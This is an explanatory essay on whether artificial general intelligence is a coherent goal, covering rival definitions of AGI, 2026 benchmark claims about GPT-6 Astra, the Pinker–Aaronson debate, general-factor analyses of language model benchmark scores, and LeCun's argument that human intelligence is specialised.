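# Is Artificial General Intelligence a Coherent Goal? The Dispute over Scaling, World Models and Values

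## What AGI means and what it would take for the goal to be coherent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds a human across a broad range of mental abilities, unlike a system that does one job, such as playing chess or recognising speech. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined the phrase in a 1997 paper for a nanotechnology conference, but hardly anyone noticed. Shane Legg came up with it again in the early 2000s, when he and the researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a term to distinguish their ambitions from the single-task programs of the day, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and put the phrase on the front page of its first business plan. OpenAI made AGI its mission in 2015.

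Nobody settled what would count. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list nearly twenty definitions of AGI and neighbouring ideas. Most of the influential ones belong to one of five families:

- Beating humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, and Michael Bhaskar gave a very demanding version in 2023: all human cognitive skills, performed better than the smartest humans.
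- Beating humans at most economically valuable work, which is the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter.
- Matching a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of mental ability, the standard that Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Definition of AGI*.
- Learning new skills efficiently. The researcher François Chollet holds that what a system already knows is poor evidence of intelligence, and that the speed at which it picks up something new is better evidence.
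- Achieving goals in any environment. Goertzel's rough version is a system with general scope that generalises well across goals and contexts.

From here on, AGI means by default a system that outperforms humans at almost all cognitive tasks. "Cognitive" excludes physical skill. An older test, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, and common definitions gradually narrowed to what a person can do at an internet-connected computer, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024).

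People also confuse AGI with superintelligence, an AI system far beyond the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Breadth and level of ability are separate. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (the text-predicting networks behind chatbots), which were general but barely articulate.

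### One system, several verdicts

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Whether he is right depends on which definition he meant.

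Astra looks best on learning efficiency. The ARC Prize foundation, whose tests build on Chollet's ideas, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its test ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the aim by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's own system for preserving its earlier reasoning, and 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. With OpenAI's system it also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is about the strongest evidence a test could give that a model meets the definition, but ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and the real world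 mostly doesn't.

Nobody knows whether Astra is AGI by the definition in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI reported no Astra result on GDPval, a test made of economically valuable tasks, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) pointed out. The nearest evidence concerns other models. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a test of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects to a professional standard, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best published figure before that round was 4.17%, so the rise is steep, but 15.8% is still far from the "most" in OpenAI's definition. Even a high score would not settle the matter. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue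 that the tasks in such tests are too neatly defined and self-contained to show that AI can do a whole job.

Matching a well-educated adult is a harder standard than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues give ten abilities equal weight, and in their 2025 tests OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. Astra could meet the standard only if OpenAI had fixed that memory problem.

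Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian technology news site Information Age he was very confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He may well be right, but a system that can do "almost all" cognitive tasks may still fail at some, and nobody has said how many failures are allowed.

The remaining definitions give even more varied answers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. By that definition, Astra easily qualifies. The ability to achieve goals in any environment comes in degrees, so defining AGI that way gives no yes or no answer until someone picks a threshold. Kahn recounts a report that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft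 defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI had not come near that mark and was still losing money in 2025. Brockman said at the Astra briefing that the term no longer triggers anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) ran the same exercise more formally, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. It tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, failed under those based on psychological testing, skill acquisition and graded levels of ability, and was undecided under the economic definition for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose the definitions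 and did all the scoring, so the exact pattern of results deserves little weight. The explanation that rival tests of AGI disagree because they measure different quantities is more convincing.

### Four senses of "coherent"

People can disagree about what a word means even when each meaning is coherent. "Football" refers to different games in Manchester and Dallas, and both have clear rules. Someone who calls AGI an incoherent goal could be making any of four complaints, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

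A goal is *consistent* if its description contains no contradiction. Drawing a square circle, for example, is not a consistent goal. AGI in the default sense, a machine that outdoes people at almost all of the tasks people do, seems consistent. The AI researcher Yann LeCun's objection that full generality is impossible counts against a different goal, a machine that excels at every possible problem.

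A goal is *recognisable* if we could tell that someone had met it. We can use a stopwatch to check whether a runner has broken four minutes for the mile, but we have no comparable test for whether a person has become wise, even though the word is meaningful. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" has the same problem. People differ by individual, culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks or way to combine the results, so the comparison has no fixed reference point. This is right about the bare phrase, but it is much less damaging to a definition that specifies the people, the tasks and the scoring method, as Hendrycks and colleagues try to do. Critics can still dispute those choices, but they would then be disputing where to set the threshold, not whether we could tell that a system had met it.

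A goal is *unified* if it names one property rather than several. Height is one property, but fitness combines several, so a champion weightlifter may have poor endurance. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems call for different abilities, which can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. However, an old finding is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Many psychologists attribute this to a general factor, *g*, while others think the tests mostly measure what a culture happens to teach. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson have debated closely related questions.

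Even if Gopnik is right, a list of abilities can be a sensible target, just as the decathlon is for athletes. But progress on one ability may not bring progress on the rest, which weakens the hope that a single method will achieve them all.

A goal is *realisable* if someone could build the thing with finite resources. We can describe a perpetual motion machine and would recognise one if we saw it, but the laws of thermodynamics rule it out. Human brains show that physical things can have the breadth of human ability, so it is hard to argue that AGI is physically impossible. The more practical dispute is about method. Evidence that enlarging today's models won't produce AGI does little to show that nobody can build it.

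### How language models learn, and what they may lack

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict text. They split an enormous collection of writing into short pieces called tokens and feed the network a stretch of them. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the error is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a huge number of examples. The finished model writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

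In this first stage, pretraining, a system learns to predict the next word, which sounds too simple a task to produce anything like intelligence. Agüera y Arcas argues in Musser's article that the task is special because doing it well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. For example, a system that has learned that ice melts in heat can more easily finish a sentence that begins with ice cubes left out in the sun.

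Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Much of this is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. For example, the model attempts a programming problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the steps that earned a good mark more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend).

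Scaling means improving a model with more parameters, data and computation, without a new kind of design. It can happen in pretraining, in reinforcement learning or while the model is answering. Fried reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 AI chips in Texas, in its largest training run to date. The ARC Prize results give one example of scaling while a model is answering. In the standard set-up, Astra scored 17.5% at its low reasoning-effort setting and 62.7% at its highest, but it scored 35.2% with the setting at "none", so more effort did not always raise the score.

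Kriuk (2026), a sceptic, sums up the case for scaling in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*: "If scale produced these capabilities, more scale will produce the rest." Kriuk objects that larger models cover more tasks but stay fixed in structure and dependent on human design choices. Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9% doesn't fit either account neatly, because the model was the same in both cases and the difference lay in how the surrounding software preserved its reasoning.

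Sceptics of scaling name several things they think more text and more chips will not supply. One is a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, especially in response to one's own actions. A person carrying a full cup of coffee slows down before the doorstep because they can foresee the spill. In the ARC games, Astra wrote down compact rules for what each control did and used them to plan. In a separate trial with coding tools, it wrote a program that checked its predictions against what then happened. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who for nearly a decade has argued for AI that builds explicit symbolic models, welcomed this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but added that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. A world model inside the network, if there is one, would be harder to inspect than rules in a model's notes because it would be encoded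 somewhere among billions of numbers.

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, causes and people that lets humans handle ordinary situations they have not met before. Hendrycks and colleagues test for it with questions such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, or whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. GPT-4, a model from 2023, already got full marks on that part of their test. So the serious disagreement is about whether LLMs reliably use the same knowledge when they have to act without being asked about it.

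Values here are anything that makes a system rank some outcomes above others, such as goals, preferences, rewards or penalties. They need not be morally good or involve feelings. A car's satellite navigation shows how values differ from a world model. Its map and traffic estimates form a modest world model, because they predict where each road leads and how long it takes, but they give no reason to drive anywhere. The driver supplies the values by choosing a destination and preferring to avoid tolls.

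### Why the dispute matters

Musser says the term AGI has steered trillions of dollars of investment. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (Science, 2024), Mitchell noted that large technology companies and governments were making important decisions based on what they thought AGI would entail, while AI researchers were still debating whether it meant "anything coherent at all". Laws that refer to AGI are also affected by its unclear meaning. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all of the definitions.

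In 2026 public statements about AGI became hard to reconcile. In March a podcaster defined AGI as an AI able to build a company worth $1 billion, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, replied that "we've achieved AGI". Later in the same conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. In September he announced that AGI had arrived with Astra. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and also suggested that it was "sort of" here. A year earlier, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender had gone further in *The Myth of AGI* (2025), describing the term as a vague signifier that helps technology executives raise money and avoid accountability. They could be right about the motives and the goal could still be clear, since executives can use a clear goal for the same purposes.

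Underneath the slogans, the two sides part on five questions:

1. Is there one thing to aim at, or a collection of abilities that happen to share a name?
2. Is scaling enough to reach it, or does it take a new kind of design?
3. Does a system that pursues goals across many situations need a world model, or can it manage with a large enough stock of learned responses?
4. Do trained language models already contain world models, and if so, how good are they?
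5. Where do a system's goals come from, given that its first training rewards nothing except predicting the next piece of text?

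## The argument that intelligence is a set of mechanisms, not one quantity

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks general intelligence is not a single thing that AI research could aim at. He set out his reasons in June 2022, after a long email argument about GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on AI safety, published the essay on his blog with a reply and a rejoinder. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) identified the main disagreement as whether "general intelligence" is a coherent concept.

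Pinker complains that most descriptions of AGI are either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular, because it leaves "smarter" undefined. A power to solve any problem whatever is mystical. He would rather define intelligence by what it does, and his argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment".
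2. A goal is neither intelligent nor stupid in itself, so something outside the system has to build it in. Natural selection did this for humans.
3. No physical system knows all the laws of the world it lives in.
4. So there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.
5. So there will be no wonder algorithm, only better and better gadgets.

The definition in step 1 is reasonable, and supporters of AGI often use a similar one. Step 2 is a claim about where values come from, and Pinker's opponents can accept it here without weakening their case much. Step 3 is true, but it only rules out omniscience. Humans don't know all the laws of their world either, and AGI in the default sense only has to outdo humans.

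Step 4 doesn't follow. Pinker's example is that a basketball strategy can be smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules. Andrew Gauthier, a commenter on Aaronson's post, pointed out that the same player can work out a good strategy for either game, and can also drive a car and empty a dishwasher. Each goal may have its own best strategy without needing a separate system to find it. Satellite navigation is a counterexample, because its goals come from outside, as step 2 requires, yet one route-finding program serves every destination on the map.

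To fix this step in his argument, Pinker would have to show that methods that work for one goal are mostly useless for others. He could cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which says that no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems, but nobody needs a machine that solves all possible problems. His essay relies more on asking why anyone would want a general system. He asks who cares whether the best driverless car would also make a good babysitter. That is a fair question about what is worth building, but it doesn't settle whether a general system is possible.

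### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admits that he has no principled definition of general intelligence, let alone of superintelligence. Instead, he imagines an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said in a given situation, but thinks a thousand times faster and never ages. Given the physics Einstein had in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later.

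If nothing else worked, a computer could run this AI by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. This depends on thinking being a kind of computation, which Aaronson assumes Pinker accepts. Aaronson adds John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all sped up and able to confer with thousands of copies of one another. He argues that almost anyone would call the result superintelligent, so the only remaining question is whether engineers can build something like it. He allows that they might not be able to for millennia.

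This is a good argument that superintelligence is recognisable, because one clear example is enough to show that, but it doesn't show that intelligence is a single quantity. Aaronson's list even supports Pinker's view a little, because it would not need to include Austen if Einstein's gift were good for everything.

Pinker argued this further in his rejoinder, writing that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein." In the early 1950s Einstein held that only a world government could prevent humanity from destroying itself. Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombing unless it submitted to world government. Pinker doubts that anyone would call a machine superintelligent for producing such advice in seconds. He is right that brilliance in physics doesn't carry over to everything, but an AI that discovered relativity in a week would still be astonishingly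 good at physics.

He also argued that speed matters less than it seems, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each theory could be written as a string of *n* binary digits, there would be 2ⁿ strings to search, and each extra digit would double that number. A thousandfold increase in speed would extend the search to theories about ten digits longer, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A search that used to cover every 50-digit theory in a given time would now cover every 60-digit theory, but it still wouldn't reach a true theory with 500 digits.

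Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". Einstein had some way of finding the few theories worth considering, rather than trying them one after another, and the simulated Einstein has the same ability because it is a copy. Aaronson sped up the simulation only after assuming that ability. Extra speed does little for blind search but helps a great deal when a thinker already knows where to look, so Aaronson has the better argument.

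Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who often writes with Gary Marcus, had a better objection. He argued that a mediocre scientist from 1910 who rejected atoms and Darwinian evolution would, if sped up a thousandfold, probably just produce thousands of mediocre papers. Davis accepted that a sped-up Einstein would have produced his famous work within about a week, but saw no reason to be confident about what would come next. The real Einstein was much less productive in his later decades. Aaronson thought it was radical, and certainly not a sensible default, to claim that a thousand years at Einstein's peak would have yielded little more, but nobody has evidence either way.

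Pinker's last point about speed was that scientists have to wait for particle accelerators and clinical trials. This waiting limits the gain from faster thinking. If a project spends 90% of its time on thinking and 10% on waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking makes it only ten times faster. How much this limit matters depends on the science. Mateus Araújo, another commenter, argued that the theoretical groundwork for special relativity was in place by 1862. If so, a fast enough thinker could have developed the theory 43 years earlier without waiting for anyone else's work.

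### Superpowers, square circles and computers

When the debate resumed in July 2022, as Aaronson relates in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to a superpower. He argued that although anyone can define "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision, enormous strength and so on, and would recognise Superman, no single advanced physiology produces all those abilities. Athletes can't get them by taking ever more steroids, and the machines we have that fly use different technologies from those that detect X-rays.

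By this stage Pinker and Aaronson were using "coherent" differently. Pinker agreed that people could define superintelligence and would know it if they saw it, but wrote that this "does not make it coherent in the sense of being physically realizable". For Aaronson, coherent basically meant "we could recognize it if we saw it", so he counted a perpetual motion machine as coherent, though impossible, but not a square circle. He was surprised because he had thought Pinker was denying that anyone could recognise superintelligence. Pinker then clarified that the word "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world", which is mainly an objection to treating it as one thing.

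In the terms used earlier, they agree that superintelligence is recognisable. Nobody in the exchange found the idea self-contradictory, as a square circle is. They still disagree about whether it is realisable and whether it is unified.

Aaronson has the better case on the first of these. He points out that the human brain had to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy, and that evolution never selected it for algebraic number theory. It would be an odd coincidence if the brain were also close to the best thinker physics allows. Pinker offers a warning from history, the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people in the 1960s expected and nobody found worth making, but he names no physical obstacle.

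It is harder to show that intelligence has a single mechanism. Aaronson replied to the superpower comparison by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a future device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar, ordering food and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic might ask what one power could do all of that. A general-purpose computer can, because it follows stored instructions and can do any of these jobs once someone supplies the right ones. The example shows that one mechanism can underlie a set of abilities that seems absurd, but not that one mechanism underlies the abilities we call intelligence.

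The comparison also partly supports Pinker, because each of those uses needed its own software. Programmers took decades to write it all, and a computer full of separately written programs looks a lot like a box of gadgets. Pinker stressed how hard even one gadget can be to build. His example was driving, which has a simple goal and only three degrees of freedom in the output, yet AI had still not mastered it in 2022 after enormous investment. Aaronson thought that this was a matter of timescale, and that the imaginary sceptic would have given the first computer designers excellent practical advice but been wrong about what was possible. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but they depend heavily on engineering aimed specifically at driving.

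### Pinker's own belief in *g*

Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's, noticed a tension in Pinker's position. Pinker has long defended *g*, the general factor in human intelligence tests, which Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. A single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in people's scores (Krakauer 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*), and *g* also correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the cortex. Constantin asked why, if *g* measures something real, a machine couldn't have much more of it than any human. Shane Legg had discussed the same question in his 2008 doctoral thesis.

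Pinker answered that *g* describes differences among people, within the narrow range of human ability. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody designs a supercar by extrapolating it. He also noted that simple programs in the 1970s could already recall strings of digits, a task on IQ tests, far better than any person, but were no closer to curing cancer.

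This is a good but limited answer to Constantin. Human brains all have much the same design, so anything that makes the design run better, such as faster nerve signals, could raise scores on many tests at once. The digit-recall program shares nothing with that design, and its one superhuman score does not help predict its others. Test scores that are correlated among people may therefore not be correlated among machines.

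Scores on different tests can rise and fall together among machines, as they do among people, so Pinker was too quick to write that asking for the IQ of GPT-3 made no sense. Researchers have since given thousands of language models the same sets of tests, which lets them check whether the models' scores follow this pattern.

### How to extract a general factor

Suppose five AI models take three tests, with the invented scores below. The average on every test is 60.

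| Model | Maths | Coding | Reading | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 40 | −1.8 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 60 | −1.1 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 50 | −0.4 |
| D | 70 | 80 | 80 | +1.8 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 70 | +1.5 |

The first step is to put the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation (here about 15.8). The next is to calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. Maths correlates at 0.8 with both coding and reading, and coding correlates at 0.7 with reading.

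The next step is to find the weighted sum of the three rescaled scores that spreads the models out as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum, called the first principal component, is 0.59 × maths + 0.57 × coding + 0.57 × reading, and the last column shows its value for each model. Its variance, a measure of spread, is 2.53. Each rescaled test has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3, and the first component accounts for 2.53/3, or 84%, of it. If the tests had been unrelated, it would have accounted for only a third.

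The 84% means that one number per model reproduces most of the table. Model E is the best at maths, but D ranks first overall. Researchers usually also check that a component is larger than one that random numbers would produce, and discard it if it isn't. Factor analysis, a closely related method, separates what the tests share from what is specific to each.

None of this identifies a cause. As Pinker told Aaronson, a set of correlated scores will always yield such a component. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 how one could arise without any general ability. If there are 100 unrelated small skills and each test draws on a random 60 of them, any two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.6. With ten such tests, the first component will account for about 64% of the variance, more than *g* usually does in humans.

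### One factor across AI models

Several teams have run this kind of analysis on real models. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a public leaderboard of open models, which anyone can download, after removing near-duplicates. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used a larger set from the same leaderboard and different reasoning tasks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used ten common benchmarks. Krakauer compiled scores from developers' reports and outside evaluators. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analysed recent frontier models, the most capable available.

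| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance on the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% (of the variance the tests share) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *One Capability or Many?* | frontier models | 12 | 79% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the methods and numbers of tests differ. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a lower figure, about half, for a broader collection of newer benchmarks. But the first factor is large in every analysis, and usually larger than in humans. A language model that is much better than another at coding is therefore probably better at science questions too.

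Ilić and Gignac nevertheless declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence. They thought the factor was probably inflated because the tests were too similar, and they expected a true AGI to do well on spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

Kearns argues that the general factor mostly measures model size, because larger models do better on almost everything. After Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In a more elaborate analysis that also accounted for size, three factors replaced the single dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor is illusory.

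That is too strong. A correlation of 0.48 is still substantial, and size explained less than half of the differences between models on the original factor. Kearns's new analysis also did more than add model size. It rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the difficulty of gaining points near the top. When Kearns rescaled the scores without adding size, the factors came out almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling apparently split the dominant factor into three. Even if the original factor were only size, that would not undermine the case for building AGI by making models bigger.

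Progress over time can also inflate the factor. A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at nearly everything, which makes any two tests look related. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures, which show a typical correlation of 0.68 even between benchmarks from different fields. Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each test. The first factor's share then fell from 90% to 77%, but every pair of tests still correlated positively.

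Krakauer also argues that the general factor has been weakening since early 2024 as developers specialise. It accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and for 77% among those released in the next six months. However, each figure is based on only seven models. *One Capability or Many?* found 79% among frontier models in 2026, which does not suggest a further fall, although the tests were different.

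Krakauer's evidence that models trade one ability off against another is weaker still. After subtracting the general factor, Krakauer found that the remaining scores on different tests had an average correlation of −0.24. But the factor weighted the five tests almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a high one on one test has to be offset by low ones on others. This alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

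A large factor therefore remains after the obvious corrections, and Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for it. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. In the deep world, step 4 of Pinker's argument is false, at least for machines of this kind. In the contingent world, Pinker is largely right about how intelligence works, and companies are selling many separate mechanisms as one product.

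Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent world. Its analysis found a second, much smaller component, on which models score highly if they are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced maths. The top scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the component's name, "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefits apparently did not spread to everything else. The component was only borderline significant, so this evidence is tentative. There are past examples of both worlds. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, whereas early language models, trained only to predict web text, beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

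Factor analysis also detects only differences in performance, which is a serious limitation when assessing AGI. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores have no variance and can't correlate with anything, so the general factor doesn't reflect the missing ability. GPT-5's zero for storing new long-term memories is the kind of gap that could go unnoticed this way. Similarly, *g* in people doesn't measure abilities that nearly everyone has, such as learning a first language. A machine could therefore have the highest general factor score of any model and still lack an ability that every five-year-old has.

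Models have uneven abilities by human standards. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call them "jagged" because they reach expert level on many hard tasks and fail others that most people find simple. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and must avoid reopening boxes already known to be empty. People mostly lost points by forgetting where they had looked, and scored 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the picture, though the text contained no new information. Only GPT-5 and Google's Gemini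 3 Pro scored lower on roughly the same versions of the tests as people did.

For this reason, some researchers prefer to describe a model by a profile of its abilities rather than a single score. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's "ability profile" to predict how well it will do on unfamiliar tasks. Such a profile is compatible with a strong general factor, just as a high IQ is compatible with being bad at drawing.

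Epoch AI suggests testing the deep explanation with an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for, to see whether scores on it follow the general factor. A study by Haznitrama and colleagues comes close to a first test of this kind. Averaged over the study's three tests, the models' scores correlated at 0.86 with their scores on standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation would predict. But the correlation was only 0.09 for picture puzzles that involve finding the missing piece of a pattern, a classic measure of *g* in humans. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on ten models at most.

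## The argument that human intelligence is specialised and full generality is impossible

Pinker doubts that intelligence is one quantity. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years a leading AI researcher at Meta, objects instead that not even humans have general intelligence. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he called AGI a misnomer because "human intelligence is actually quite specialized". That December he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports.

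LeCun and three co-authors made the full case in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution made humans good at what survival required, such as moving about, seeing and planning, and left us unable to notice most of what we can't do. People who call humans general usually mean that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, or that a human can train for any job from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They think both claims are circular, because we choose the tasks from what humans do and then call humans general for being able to do them.

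Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. Writing a program that beats him is no longer very difficult. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen looks good only next to other humans. On the podcast, LeCun attributed this weakness to limited memory. If each position allows 30 moves, looking four moves ahead means considering 30⁴, or 810,000, positions, far more than a human can keep track of.

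This shows that human chess is far from the best possible chess, but it shows much less about breadth. Someone who plays chess, drives, cooks and reads contracts, all far below the theoretical limit, still does four different things. The other example, echolocation, is more relevant because humans seem to lack the skill altogether. However, some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, though none of them could catch a moth that way.

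If humans really are narrow, AGI in the default sense gets easier, because a machine has less to outdo.

The paper also sets three tests for a definition of AI's long-term goal: the goal must be feasible and internally consistent, and progress towards it must be clearly measurable. It finds that the popular definitions of AGI all fail. It judges definitions that cover everything computable to be infeasible, and those based on human abilities or paid work to be inconsistent because they call something general that isn't. The paper's table marks OpenAI's definition as both inconsistent and impossible to assess.

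The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the word "general". The goal of matching a well-educated adult contains no contradiction, and dropping that word from its name would remove the fault. Goldfeder and colleagues expected this objection and answer that the name of a field's goal matters, because researchers who think humans are general will try to copy humans and overlook useful tasks that no human can do. That is a reasonable warning about priorities, but it applies more to definitions that require a copy of human abilities than to one that requires a machine to surpass them.

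### Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, responded to the podcast on X within days, writing that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues describe universal intelligence as acting intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis seems to use general intelligence in a weaker sense, to mean the capacity to learn any computable task given enough time, memory and data. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it is learning.

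Hassabis describes human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, and infers that they can in theory learn anything computable. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

This is a weak argument, because running a procedure is different from discovering it. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but it learns nothing until somebody installs software that learns. Running a procedure can also take too long to be practical. With enough paper, a person could work through a chess program's instructions by hand and beat Carlsen. But if the program examines ten million positions a second and the person needs a minute for each, the person would need 19 years without sleep to reproduce one second of the program's search.

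Goldfeder and colleagues give much the same answer. They write that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, finite memory, time and attention leave us only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". Some arithmetic supports this claim. A rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions has to cover 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, so an arbitrary rule of this kind takes about a million binary digits to write down. With 40 questions, it takes about a trillion.

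They are right about that, but it is equally true of every computer we could build. Nearly all of those rules are patternless tables that nobody would ever want to learn, so the share of all conceivable problems that humans can solve is very weak evidence of the share of real problems they can solve.

Hassabis made a better argument by turning the chess example around. He found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. LeCun's side could answer that people invented chess to suit human minds, so our enjoyment of it is no sign of breadth. That answer works for chess but not for quantum mechanics, which nobody designed and which physicists learned even though it is deeply at odds with everyday intuition.

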